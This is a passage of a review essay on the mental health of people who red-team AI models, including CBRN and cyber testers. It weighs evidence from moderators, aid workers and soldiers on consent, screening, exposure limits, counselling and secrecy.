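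Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of red-teaming from that of thinking about a painful subject for 45 minutes. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had a bigger rise in negative feelings, which suggests that part of the distress came from doing something hard. The researchers also took the second measurement straight after the task, when people probably felt worst, and before a meditation break. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers did no long-term follow-up.

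An older paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), reports contrary evidence from a project in which Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make early chatbots behave badly. It concludes from surveys and informal feedback that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

The workers had a good deal of control over the task. Anthropic warned them about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and allowed them to stop after each set of five conversations. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. People who disliked the task could do less of it, so most of the work fell to people who could tolerate it. Some may also have wanted to sound cheerful because Anthropic was paying them by the task.

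The two results are compatible. The Korean participants had to work on a prejudice that had hurt them personally, while Anthropic's crowdworkers could avoid topics that felt too personal. The Korean result also shows that someone can find a session upsetting and still want to do more, so a survey that measures only enjoyment could miss the distress.

### When the material is technical

None of these researchers studied people who test whether a model can help with a CBRN attack or a serious cyberattack. The claims below about such testers are inferences from the nature of their work and from what seems to cause harm elsewhere.

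Intrusive images are probably a much smaller problem for people who test models for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese red-teamers suffered most from pictures and video. Moderators find smaller images and muted videos easier to bear, and participants in the virtual version of Milgram's experiment were less stressed when the learner appeared only as text. A laboratory protocol or a page of code gives the reader even less to picture. Text can still hurt, as it did in the Korean sessions, but that text insulted the people reading it.

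Hazardous evaluations also differ in how much testers have to think about victims. A biologist who writes questions about failed experiments may go all day without thinking of one, but Anthropic's specialists could hardly avoid it, because each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model. An expert who has treated poisoned patients or studied an outbreak might picture the consequences much more vividly than a crowdworker could.

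The blurred sense of self probably matters less as well. Pendse and colleagues think red-teaming a generative model is unlike ordinary security testing because it draws on the tester's identity and life experience as well as their expertise. A chemist who checks a synthesis for errors relies on expertise and hardly at all on identity or life experience. Cyber specialists' work is even closer to ordinary security testing, where people have long attacked systems with the owner's permission and thought of themselves as the good side.

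It is harder to predict whether testers will feel guilty about being good at the job. Finding a serious flaw in a model might feel like solving a technical puzzle, and testers from biodefence have spent their careers thinking about attacks in order to stop them. But a young scientist whose employer asks for a plan to kill thousands of people may feel guilty, particularly if the plan is good.

These differences affect which protections make sense. Gauthier and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers the same protections they propose for moderators, including changes to the software interface, but tools that blur pictures or slow down video do not help someone reading a written protocol.

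The differences between red-teaming and moderation also affect what employers should measure. Gillespie and colleagues point out that repeated exposure to traumatic content at work can count towards a diagnosis of PTSD. A plan for an attack that has never happened may not count. A tester who becomes ill might instead have anxiety, depression or lasting guilt, and an employer who gave the team only a PTSD questionnaire could wrongly conclude that everyone was fine. A measure of general distress would be better.

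### Responsibility, secrecy and fear

Other pressures, mainly responsibility, could be at least as strong for people who test models for dangerous capabilities as for any moderator. A moderator has usually finished with a video after removing it, but a chemist who discovers that a model gives useful help with a weapon now knows something dangerous and has probably had to write it down. The company hired the chemist because they can tell whether a chatbot's instructions would work, which Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 might have been unable to do.

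Missing a dangerous capability could be worse, because a tester who passed a model that later helped an attacker might never get over it. Testers may also face the pressure that Ren and colleagues describe, since a dangerous finding can delay a release that their managers badly want. A tester who gives in to that pressure has more to feel guilty about afterwards.

Responsibility can make the work rewarding too. A tester who finds a dangerous capability gives the company a chance to deal with it before release, while most moderators can't do the same with the material they see. But testers need to hear what happened next. Workshop participants in research by Zhang and colleagues agreed strongly that people in these jobs lack closure about the good their work does, and interviewees said the sensitivity of the material made such news hard to get. Information about CBRN weapons and unrepaired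 software flaws is even more sensitive. A contractor who reports a serious problem in the last week of a project may never learn whether anyone fixed it.

Secrecy also limits what testers can tell other people. Pendse and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure agreements may cover the flaws a red-teamer finds but not the red-teamer's feelings, so people from different companies could meet to discuss how the work affects them. That could help someone who has spent a week reading racist abuse, because everyone knows roughly what it is like. It would help less if the finding itself is frightening. A virologist can tell a friend that her work has been worrying, but not that a model has just solved a problem she had thought would stop most attackers.

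Content workers avoid talking about their work at home to protect their families. In an interview with Zhang and colleagues, one compared talking to loved ones about the job to "second-hand smoke". People who test for CBRN risks also worry that an honest conversation could spread dangerous information.

Isolation makes this worse. There are few experts in any one kind of weapon, and some of them test models at home, with no colleagues to turn to. Intelligence analysts and military cyber operators are a better comparison than moderators, because they too handle dry material that they can't discuss with their families. But they normally work in the same building as colleagues with the same clearance, so even reassuring findings about those jobs might not hold for a freelance virologist.

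Some testers may also fear that someone will target them. Extremism researchers face a similar risk, since the people they study may notice them and retaliate. A criminal or a foreign government would more likely approach a model tester to get a model without safeguards or a list of unfixed flaws. The interviews and surveys of red-teamers don't mention this fear, perhaps because few of the participants had access worth stealing. The fear is probably slight for most testers, but it may be reasonable for the few with the most sensitive access. Employers would help those testers more by keeping their names out of published reports than by offering a course in managing anxiety.

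## Recruitment, informed consent and psychological screening

An employer can protect testers before they see anything hazardous, either by telling applicants honestly what the job involves or by turning away those the work seems likely to harm. Disaster relief organisations often try to turn away vulnerable applicants, although the evidence for doing so is poor. Describing the job honestly is easier, but some people who recruit for unpleasant AI work avoid it.

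### What workers hear before they start

Alice Qian of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues have studied this twice in crowdsourcing, where people pick up short paid tasks from a website. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, 16 of them in industry. Most of the tasks involved hate speech or stereotypes, and nine designers had asked workers to provoke a model into harmful output.

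The designers' warnings varied widely. One told workers that they would see hate speech and explained why it might upset them. Another mentioned only that there might be "sensitive or controversial material", and a third thought an accurate description of the task was warning enough. The designers mostly guessed how much workers could take, and one assumed that anyone who uses the internet regularly is already hardened to such material.

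Designers left out information because they feared fewer people would sign up, the project would slow down, or a warning would bias the answers. One designer described a task about sensitive topics as a request for opinions on a computer system. Another chose not to restrict a task to workers who had agreed to sensitive material, because the project needed people who were somewhat sensitive to it. Designers rarely faced consequences for failing to warn workers. Only one designer described a company department that reviewed every task before launch.

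In most hazardous evaluations, fear of bias is a poor reason for not warning applicants about the content. A company hires a chemist for their considered judgment, which should not change because they knew beforehand that the question would be about a weapon. Fear of losing applicants is a more serious reason, since there are few experts. But the company also loses an expert who leaves in the first week because nobody warned them, and that expert may take sensitive knowledge with them.

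The second study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), drew on hour-long design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. Workers wanted to know what the material would contain. They wanted to be able to skip parts of a task or stop without a penalty, and several wanted to be paid for the part they had finished. One had found a section stressful but felt there was "no option than to complete it". Some wanted a reply when they complained, because silence made them feel that nobody had listened.

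The workers also wanted higher pay. One earned about $12.50 an hour, and several suggested $30 to $50 for this kind of work. Some task designers were willing to pay more but worried that a bonus would tempt people into tasks that would hurt them. That concern is a good reason not to pay extra for the worst tasks, but it is only a weak argument against paying everyone well.

Eleven workers are too few to show what most workers want, and those who had quit after a bad experience were probably missing from the sample. None of the eleven tested models for CBRN or serious cyber risks. Still, their requests have little to do with hate speech, and a biologist on an hourly contract would probably make the same ones.

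### Consent to secret work

A virologist who applies to test a model can't be told everything in advance, because the test questions, the technical details of a scenario and any unrepaired software flaws must stay secret. But the employer can usually describe the nature of the work. Anthropic has already told the public that its specialists each developed a catastrophic scenario with a model, so telling applicants would reveal nothing new. Employers should tell applicants anything that would neither help an attacker nor spoil the test.

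Applicants mainly need to know what kind of material they will handle, how intense it is and how often they will see it. An employer might write: "You will work with text, never images. On about one day in five, you will plan an attack on people, using a model that does not refuse. On other days, you will write questions about failed experiments." One platform executive told Qian and colleagues that workers should be told the odds of seeing each type of harmful content, such as one in 100. An AI company could work out similar figures from its earlier testing.

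The secrecy is itself one of the job's risks, so applicants should hear about it too. They need to know:

- how long the non-disclosure agreement lasts, and what they may tell a doctor, a therapist or a partner
- whether the company will publish their name
- whether the work will restrict what they can publish or where they can work later
- how closely the company will watch what they do

Testers can only partly withdraw their consent. Someone who quits after a month will see no new material, but they can't forget what they have learned and still can't talk about it. An employer should therefore explain the lasting obligations before showing an applicant anything secret.

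A harmless sample of the work would help applicants see whether they would be good at the job. A biologist could get an ordinary laboratory procedure with a mistake in it, and a cyber specialist could get a software flaw that was repaired years ago. But a sample safe enough to send to a stranger leaves out whatever makes the real work disturbing, so it doesn't show applicants how they would feel about it. To give them some idea, the employer could add a published account of a past attack, including what happened to the victims, and arrange a conversation with someone who already does the work. Applicants who pass the security checks could then learn more before they sign a contract.

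Even a well-informed applicant may misjudge how the work will affect them. One crowdworker didn't know they couldn't bear to see people injured until a task showed them a violent fight. Others had grown used to harmful material, and one task designer worried that this numbness makes workers pay less attention to their own wellbeing. So an employer should ask for consent again after the first week and whenever the work changes.

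### Can employers pick out the vulnerable?

Applicants can't always predict how they will react, but a psychologist might be able to. Kim and colleagues turned away volunteers with signs of trauma from their Korean red-teaming study, which was a reasonable precaution for a 45-minute session that didn't affect anyone's career. An employer who did the same would be denying people a job, and would need better evidence that the screening works.

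The largest body of evidence comes from disaster relief. *The usefulness of pre-employment and pre-deployment psychological screening for disaster relief workers* (Opie, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 62 studies covering 41 possible predictors of later distress or illness. Age, sex, education, personality and ways of coping had mixed or little support. Only three predictors seemed reliable: being a volunteer rather than a professional, having had a mental illness, and having experienced major stresses such as a bereavement. A history of mental illness had the strongest support and was linked to PTSD in 10 of the 11 studies that looked for a link.

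Even these three may not predict much. Sixty of the 62 studies were cross-sectional. They measured people once, after the disaster, and relied on their memory of what they had been like before. Someone with PTSD may remember more past troubles than a healthy colleague with the same history. Illness can also change the trait being measured, which may partly explain why negative thoughts predicted later illness among the moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied. Studies of current staff also miss those who have left.

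Applicants also have a reason to lie about their mental health, so a questionnaire that identifies distressed employees in a confidential study may miss distressed applicants when a job depends on the answers. Rona, Burdett and colleagues, in *Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking*, cite an American report that soldiers disclosed much less PTSD and depression when their answers were not anonymous. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, a study of American troops bound for Afghanistan in 2007, found that the military's pre-deployment questionnaire was poor at identifying those with a recent mental health diagnosis.

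Even if everyone answers honestly and the test is fairly good, an employer who rejects everyone it flags may turn away more people who would have stayed well than people who would have fallen ill. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants would fall ill in the job, which is within the range of PTSD rates that Opie and colleagues cite for relief workers. If the test flags 70% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90, it flags seven people who would fall ill and 18 who would not, and it misses three who would.

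According to Opie and colleagues, the United States identified about two million men as likely to break down in combat during the Second World War, but most of them turned out to be resilient and effective soldiers.

Rejecting people with a history of mental illness would be just as crude. If applicants resembled Gauthier's comparison group, excluding people for past depression alone would reject about a quarter of them, many of whom recovered years ago.

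The risk posed by a history of mental illness may also depend on the employer. Opie and colleagues compare their results with an earlier review of emergency workers. By their account, it found that workers with past mental illness were no more vulnerable than their colleagues. They suspect that the emergency services protect such staff better, for instance by training managers in mental health. If so, a company could reduce the risk by improving its support. But the two groups also differ in recruitment, training and the stresses they face, which could explain the difference instead. The earlier review did find some predictors, including neuroticism and a tendency to ruminate, but the reviewers still saw no reliable way to use screening to choose better staff.

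Police who investigate child abuse online may be a closer comparison for AI testers, since they too work with material on a screen. Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg (2026), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma*, reviewed 28 studies of people in such jobs and found none that tested psychological screening before employment. The closest was a study of police family liaison work, in which officers chosen through a selection process had about as much secondary trauma as the others. The review's abstract reports "no benefit" from screening, but it would be more accurate to call screening untested.

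### Screening people who already have the job

The best experiment on screening concerns current staff. Rona and colleagues studied British soldiers and marines who had recently returned from Afghanistan. They randomly assigned 274 platoons (6,350 people) to screening and 160 platoons (3,840 people) to a control group. Everyone who took part filled in a computer questionnaire on PTSD, depression, anxiety and drinking 6 to 12 weeks after coming home. The screening group could then see advice based on their answers, such as a recommendation to visit a doctor, while the control group got only general advice about where to find help.

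Between 10 and 24 months later, the two groups were about equally healthy. The odds of PTSD were 8% lower in the screened group, but the confidence interval ran from 25% lower to 14% higher. The results for depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse were similar, and the screened soldiers were no more likely to seek help.

About a third of the screened group chose not to see their advice. Those with symptoms were keener to see it, yet only about a third of people with probable PTSD, depression or anxiety saw a mental health professional in the year before the follow-up, whether or not they had been screened. About half of those who were unwell at the start had recovered by the follow-up, and most of those who were unwell by then had been well at the start. A single check, however accurate, therefore mostly identifies different people from those who will be ill a year or two later, which is perhaps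 the most important result for an employer.

The trial doesn't rule out that a more thorough programme could help. Nobody interviewed the soldiers about their results or arranged treatment for them, and nearly 40% of each group did not complete the follow-up. *Workplace mental health screening* (Strudwick, Gayed and colleagues, 2023) combined results from civilian trials and found that symptoms hardly changed when employers screened staff and gave them advice or a referral (d = -0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero). Symptoms improved slightly when the programme also gave staff access to treatment (d = -0.22).

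The improvement may come from the treatment more than the screening. In one of these trials, 9,157 employees at a Dutch bank returned a questionnaire, and the researchers randomised 139 of them. Those offered sessions with a psychologist became less depressed than those who weren't. In another, at a Dutch hospital, only 5% of staff offered online self-help programmes started one. Strudwick and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

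Neil Greenberg of King's College London co-wrote much of the sceptical research, namely the disaster review, the military trial and the review of people who work with distressing material. But Strudwick's mostly Australian team reached a similar conclusion about screening alone.

### What the law allows

The Americans with Disabilities Act also limits what employers can ask. Before offering a job, an employer can't ask applicants about their mental health or give them a test designed to reveal a mental disorder. After a conditional offer it can do both, if it does so for everyone entering the same kind of job. To withdraw the offer on safety grounds, it must show through an individual assessment that the person would face or pose a significant risk of substantial harm, even with reasonable adjustments. A questionnaire score that indicates slightly higher odds of illness is unlikely to be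 enough. The act generally doesn't cover independent contractors, so the hourly biologist also has the least protection here.

Britain's Equality Act also restricts health questions before a job offer. European Union data protection law gives health information special protection, and an employer can seldom rely on an applicant's consent to collect it, because someone who needs the job isn't really free to refuse.

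Staff tend to dislike screening. In an international survey, *Values and preferences related to workplace mental health programs and interventions*, respondents recommended screening less than any other workplace mental health measure and were more worried that it would lead to stigma. An employer that does screen should have an independent occupational health service keep the answers and tell the manager only whether the person can start and what adjustments they need.

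### When someone is unwell now

The case for checking whether an applicant is currently ill is much stronger. A clinician can assess severe depression without predicting anything, and a few weeks of planning mass-casualty attacks could clearly make it worse. Rona and colleagues are sceptical of screening in general, but they cite an American study in which the military reviewed troops who were already in treatment before deploying them. The military kept some at home and monitored others, which may have reduced PTSD. The British forces already hold such reviews.

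*The occurrence of and factors associated with mental ill-health*, a review of research on humanitarian aid workers, goes further and calls screening before deployment "essential". Opie and colleagues see no role for screening until better evidence appears, but the practical recommendations are fairly similar. The aid-worker review recommends extra support and follow-up for people at higher risk. Opie and colleagues want occupational health specialists to look carefully at anyone with a history of mental illness, and say that such a history should not bar people from going.

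This suggests giving every AI tester a confidential conversation with a clinician after the job offer. Someone who is unwell could start later or begin with less disturbing work, and the company would hold the job open. People are more likely to be honest if the worst outcome is a delay. Since so many of the British soldiers recovered within two years, a delay will often be enough.

### Terms that protect people nobody can identify

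If employers can't tell who will fall ill, they need terms of employment that protect everyone. One such protection is a realistic preview of the work. Brooks and colleagues cite a study in which forensic investigators had fewer symptoms and better wellbeing if their agencies had prepared them for child abuse material. This is only a correlation, and better-run agencies probably do more both to prepare their staff and to support them in other ways. But a preview costs almost nothing, and applicants deserve one even if it has no effect on their health.

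A paid trial period would help people like the crowdworker who discovered their limits only by watching a violent video. The trial should use the least sensitive material that still resembles the job, since someone who leaves after two weeks will still know what they learned. People who want the permanent job will hide their distress during the trial, so the employer should judge only the quality of their work and let them decide whether they can cope with the material.

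The right to refuse a task or move to other work without losing pay is probably the most valuable of these protections. It protects even people whose distress nobody, including them, predicted. Employers often offer a weaker version. One task designer in *Locating Risk* told workers they could leave at any time, but those who left early were paid nothing. Paying them would seldom cost much. If a biologist on Mercor's top rate of $70 an hour stopped three hours into an eight-hour day, paying for the remaining five hours would cost $350.

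Some workers might abuse such a rule, as one of the crowdworkers acknowledged. A company could limit the abuse by offering other work instead of time off. A platform executive similarly proposed letting workers swap one harmful question for five harmless ones. A one-for-one swap would be fairer, because workers who refuse a question wouldn't have to answer more questions than those who accept it. Either swap requires a supply of harmless work, which a crowdsourcing platform may lack but an AI laboratory or a large data vendor should have.

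Proper employment with health cover is the most expensive option, and the evidence for it is indirect. Three of the four disaster studies that compared volunteers with professionals found more PTSD among the volunteers. Opie and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have less training and weaker support, which is often true of contractors as well. But some contractors, such as PhD biologists, are highly trained. *Prevalence and correlates of psychological distress*, a survey of public-sector workers, suggests that fixed-term and casual contracts may be particularly important for men's mental health, but such a survey can't show whether the contracts cause the distress.

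The practical argument is stronger. An American contractor who becomes too ill to work can lose their income when they need it to pay for treatment, which gives them a strong reason to hide problems. An employee with sick pay and insurance can report them with less financial risk. But employees also need the right to refuse assignments.

Some companies will keep using contractors, since they may need a particular specialist for only a week. They could still pay for treatment of work-related illness during the contract and for, say, a year afterwards. Otherwise, a tester who develops symptoms a month after the last session will have to pay for their own treatment while still bound by the non-disclosure agreement.

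## Limiting exposure and supporting workers

Once testers have started work, an employer can reduce how much disturbing work they do or help them cope with it. Companies that employ content moderators try both, and researchers have tested some of their methods. Many of the tests were short experiments with pictures or videos, and none involved people who test models for CBRN or serious cyber risks.

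### Hours, breaks and varied work

A daily cap limits how long someone spends on distressing material before switching to other work. Caps seem to be common in content moderation, and Gauthier and colleagues suspect that caps kept daily exposure low among the moderators they studied. But nobody seems to have run a trial of caps, or even compared moderators before and after a company introduced one.

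In Spence and DeMarco's survey, only daily exposure was associated with clearly more distress. If that pattern holds for AI testers, three days a week without any attack planning would help them more than stopping an hour earlier each day. However, one survey is weak evidence for a staffing rule.

Caps on exposure are hard to apply when experts are scarce and the deadline is close. If each tester could plan attacks on only two days out of five, an institute with less than a week to test a model would need two and a half times as many experts. Each extra expert also learns the scenarios and could leak them, so a cap that protects testers' health can weaken security.

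An employer can avoid that problem by varying one person's work instead of passing it around a larger team. A biologist might plan attacks on Monday and Thursday and write questions about failed experiments on the other days. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues recommend varied projects for a different reason, citing research that social workers can lose compassion when their work feels like rote labour that uses only some of their skills. Nobody has tested varied assignments on red-teamers. The employer would also have to check the easier days for harmful material, because Savio and colleagues found that moderation teams assigned to milder content still sometimes came across it.

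Breaks with pleasant images have had mixed results. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people labelling videos of car accidents felt less negative if they watched landscapes or baby animals during breaks. In another experiment, cute or awe-inspiring images didn't help people moderating abusive text. According to Savio and colleagues, moderators with at least two years' experience reported more stress.

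Letting people decide when to take a break may matter more. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites research in other jobs showing that high demands combined with little control cause stress. It also quotes a psychologist who advises technology companies and suspects that being unable to get up from the desk adds to the harm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that software could look for signs of fatigue, such as slower reactions, and alert only the worker. That might suit a moderator who makes hundreds of quick decisions, but a chemist who takes an hour over one answer may have a hard question rather than be tired.

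### Changing what appears on the screen

Blurring a picture, shrinking it or removing its colour makes it less vivid. Steiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40 students reacted less strongly to blurred or smaller pictures. When researchers tried such changes with moderators at Google, greyscale improved the moderators' mood and still let them identify the most violent images, but blurring irritated them. In a later experiment, people who could unblur an image by pointing the mouse at it felt less negative than people who saw everything unblurred. This is reasonable evidence that such changes help moderators feel better during a session, but not that they make moderators less likely to fall ill after a year.

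Another idea is to interfere with the memory by playing Tetris soon after seeing something disturbing. The game may occupy the same visual memory that would otherwise store the image. In *Intrusive Memories and Voluntary Memory of a Trauma Film*, people who were reminded of a distressing film and then played Tetris had far fewer intrusive memories over the next week than people who were only reminded (d = 0.97). But the memories that remain may be just as upsetting, as the title of *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress* suggests.

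Neither method offers much to someone who reads text. Park and colleagues ran a more relevant test with their system, HateBuffer. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. One group of 20 saw the comments as written. The second group saw them with a grey bar covering the target of each attack. The third saw milder wording, written by a language model, in place of the insults. The fourth had both changes and could click to see the original.

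The participants who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, but they ended the session no happier and no less tired than the control group. Still, in interviews they described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare and kept bigoted opinions from starting to seem normal. They judged the comments about as accurately as the control group did.

With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of around 0.9 standard deviations. Only 11 of the 80 participants had ever moderated content, and the session lasted an hour. Softer text might still help people who read abuse every day, but nobody has shown that it does.

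Hiding the target of an attack is a more promising way to protect testers than softening the wording. If a scenario involves an attack on the city where the tester lives, the employer could often substitute an invented city without changing the technical question. Softer wording would be useless in most hazardous evaluations, because a chemist who has to judge whether instructions would work needs the exact instructions.

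Text can upset people even when it contains no insults. Steiger and colleagues mention that the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares texts for language research, reported nightmares among some annotators who worked intensively on ordinary news articles. Filtering could not have prevented this without removing the news itself, but shorter sessions might have helped.

### Counsellors and colleagues

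*Content moderator coping strategies*, a survey by the Middlesex researchers, found that moderators who talked to colleagues about distressing content had less distress and secondary trauma than those who didn't. The two-thirds who used their employer's wellbeing services were no better off than the rest. These findings don't necessarily mean that support from colleagues works better than counselling.

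But people usually see a counsellor because something is wrong. Suppose moderators who use a service would have averaged 18 on the CORE-10 distress scale without it, while everyone else averages 13. If counselling lowers the users' scores by five points, both groups will average 13 and the survey will show no difference, even though the counselling helped. To find out whether counselling works, researchers would need to know how distressed moderators were before they went, or offer it to some moderators later than others and compare the two groups while the second waits.

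The result for colleagues could be misleading in the opposite direction, because people who feel terrible may stop talking to anyone. The survey also groups a moderator who saw a trained trauma therapist every week with one who went to a single yoga class, if both counted these as wellbeing services.

Two other results suggest that the surveys partly measure what the employer is like. Moderators who had services available were less distressed, though using them made no apparent difference. Those who felt able to talk to their manager were also less distressed, whether or not they did so. Knowing that help exists may be reassuring, or companies that provide counselling and approachable managers may be better places to work in other ways.

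In Spence and DeMarco's later survey of a single company, service users had less secondary trauma but not significantly less distress. About 61% of all respondents said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Spence and DeMarco still call the services' limited effectiveness a "consistent finding", but two surveys of this kind are not enough to establish that.

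The evidence from other workplaces is more encouraging. Steiger and colleagues cite a review in which about 80% of employees were satisfied with workplace counselling and their symptoms improved. Some would have improved without it, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst. The reviewers also cite research in which stress programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy worked better than distraction, which is a reason to pay for a good therapist before buying recreational equipment.

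The TaskUs programme that Savio and colleagues studied in 2025 teaches coping skills before workers fall ill. Licensed professionals and trained coaches ran sessions during paid working time, with role plays, games and exercises to calm the nervous system. Attendance was 80 to 90%. Average secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, but burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly.

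The paper also describes perceived stress as stable, but the average score rose from 12.0 to 13.8 and then 15.1, moving from the "low" band into the "moderate" one. TaskUs added the stress questionnaire partway through, so nobody had both a first and a last score, and the researchers could not test the full change from first to last. The averages also come from partly different groups of people.

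In the study, moderators who stayed and kept answering did not, on average, get much worse, but without a control group it can't show that the programme was the reason. Although the paper describes 18 months of participation, the last measurement came after an average of 13.6 months in the job.

Savio and colleagues argue that denying a control group the programme would have been unethical. That assumes the programme works, which a control group would help to test. TaskUs could have introduced the programme at its sites in random order, so that everyone eventually received it.

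The Middlesex survey is one reason to encourage colleagues to support each other. Another is that testers can talk through a whole scenario with a colleague who already knows it, but not with a spouse. That may be why talking to people outside work made no apparent difference to moderators. In Gauthier's American sample, too, the number of people someone had told about the job was not significantly linked to PTSD or depression.

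Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former red-teamers to act as peer supporters. Nobody has tested this with red-teamers, but it could help those without friends on the team. If a virologist works alone at home, the company could start by giving at least one other person the same material and scheduling a weekly call between them. The calls won't fix the problem if both are distressed because their manager ignores their findings.

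### Debriefing and stepping out of role

Trials give employers good reason not to make debriefings compulsory, in which people talk through a disturbing experience soon afterwards. In *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder* (2002), Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing, mostly with individuals who had been through events such as accidents. The debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress.

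One of the trials, with burn patients, even suggested that debriefing did harm. After 13 months, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the control group. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, which may explain some of the gap. Debriefing people soon after the event may also force them to relive it before they are ready.

Soldiers who share an experience resemble a red team more than injured strangers do. Adler, Litz and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned platoons of American peacekeepers in Kosovo, totaling 952 soldiers, to group debriefing, a stress management class or only a survey. The debriefed soldiers didn't recover faster overall. They liked their sessions more than the soldiers in the class liked theirs, and the debriefing did not cause undue distress.

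Pendse and colleagues instead suggest regular meetings in which red-teamers discuss both the weaknesses they found and how it felt to exploit them, so that people learn that others have the same reactions. The trials don't rule this out, since these are routine conversations among colleagues rather than treatment after a catastrophe. But they do suggest keeping the emotional part voluntary. A team can require everyone to attend a meeting about what the model did and let each person decide whether to talk about their feelings.

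The other two practices come from the theatre. After a performance, actors "de-role" by reminding themselves who they are apart from the character, for example by thinking of the character as a separate person they know. Red-teamers could similarly think of the malicious user as someone they work with. Actors also leave the stage. Because many red-teamers work at home, Pendse and colleagues propose a digital substitute, with separate computer profiles, usernames and chat applications for playing the attacker and for ordinary work.

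Neither separate accounts nor de-roling (deliberately stepping out of a character) has been tested in trials with red-teamers, and Pendse and colleagues cite mainly guidance and reports from the theatre. Separate accounts are still worth having because they keep hazardous outputs away from everyday email. De-roling might help someone who spends hours writing as an extremist, but it has less to offer a chemist who grades protocols without playing a role.

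A technique from war photography may be more useful to that chemist. Photographers write down in advance how stress usually shows in their behaviour, emotions, beliefs and body. One might drink more and miss deadlines, while another might feel sick or begin to doubt that the job matters. The technique is also untested, but a tester could make such a list in half an hour and give a copy to a trusted colleague, who may notice the signs first.

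### Talking about secret work

Secrecy makes all this support harder to use. Moderators already hold back when they talk to counsellors, partly for fear of traumatising them. A tester who talks to a counsellor could also break a non-disclosure agreement or reveal dangerous information. If nobody has explained exactly what is secret, a cautious tester may say nothing.

An employer could provide a cleared counsellor, a therapist it has vetted and authorised to hear about the work, so that testers can talk without censoring themselves. A counsellor who treats many testers would also come to understand the job. Moderators in the first Middlesex survey were more distressed if they thought their service didn't understand the pressures they faced, although Spence and DeMarco found no such link.

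Cleared counsellors have drawbacks, however. There would be few of them, so a tester might not be able to choose one they like. Testers may also see a counsellor approved by the security department as part of it, whatever the rules on what clinicians may report. Steiger and colleagues cite news reports alleging pressure on moderators' counsellors to reveal what people had told them. About 31% of the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed had at least some concern about confidentiality, and those who did were considerably more distressed. Each cleared counsellor is also a new insider who hears the most frightening findings of everyone they treat.

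The alternative is an ordinary counsellor, with written rules on what the tester may discuss. Much of what a therapist needs to know isn't secret. A tester could say, "On some days I plan attacks that would kill thousands of people. I keep imagining my children among the victims, and last week I found something that scared me." They would have to leave out the agent, the method, the name of any vulnerable software and what a particular model can do. A therapist usually doesn't need those facts, even when asking a patient to describe what they picture in detail.

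The rules should fit on one page and include examples like that one. They should also cover what may go into the therapist's notes and whom the tester can ask when in doubt. Testers can't rely on counselling if they have to call the legal department during a panic attack to check the rules.

There seems to be no research comparing ordinary counsellors with cleared ones, but an ordinary counsellor is probably better for most testers. They can choose someone near home who speaks their language and has no ties to their employer. The secrecy rules work worst for testers who are frightened by the secret itself. For these testers, several laboratories could share a few cleared counsellors employed by an outside organisation.

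### After the contract ends

A contractor typically loses access to the company's counsellors and colleagues when the project ends, but can become unwell later. Spence and DeMarco note that symptoms of secondary trauma may not appear immediately. Most of the British soldiers who were unwell at the end of the screening trial had been well when they first came home. No trials seem to have tested aftercare for moderators or red-teamers, so the case for it rests on the possible delay in symptoms and on fairness.

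Aftercare needn't cost much. If a session with a therapist costs $200, ten sessions cost $2,000, or about 29 hours' pay at the top rate for Mercor's biologists. The company could pay a provider in advance and receive bills that don't name the patient. Former testers would also need the one-page rules and a working contact for questions, since they must still keep secrets after they lose their work email. A short message from the provider after three months and again after a year would remind people who have forgotten the offer.

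Testers could instead keep their insurance when they change employers. Pendse and colleagues suggest an organisation modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members qualify for health cover by earning roughly $27,540 or working more than 106 days. A biologist paid $65 an hour for 20 hours a week would take about 21 weeks to earn that much. A scheme for testers would need a lower threshold to cover someone like a chemist hired for one week of frightening work.

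### Letting software do the work

Software can take over some of the testing, but experience with content moderation is a reason not to expect too much from it. Steiger and colleagues point out that people still have to label the examples an automatic filter learns from, check its decisions and handle the cases it can't. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues noted similar doubts about automated red-teaming, including whether it finds enough of the possible harms and whether it reduces people's exposure.

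By 2026, automation was saving people a lot of time in some hazardous evaluations. In OpenAI's browser test, for example, experts only had to supervise GPT-6 Astra and check its results. Checking the browser attack still required experts, who caught a flaw in the test itself. Once scientists have written the questions for a test such as TroubleshootingBench, software can also put the same questions to later models.

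Judgments about chemical and biological plans are harder to automate. Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed so widely about Mythos 5.1 that a software grader would have had no agreed answer to learn from. Some studies also require human participants because they measure how much a model helps a person, as Anthropic's November trials did.

Automation can make the remaining work worse. Pendse and colleagues expect that people will get the material that automated tools handle badly, which may be more disturbing than what they see now. Suppose a tester reads 50 outputs a day, of which five are disturbing. Software removes 40 of the harmless ones, leaving ten, half of them disturbing, and the employer refills the queue to 50 in the same proportion. The tester now reads 25 disturbing outputs a day in the same number of hours. An employer that automates should therefore limit the number of disturbing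 outputs a tester reads as well as the time spent reading them.

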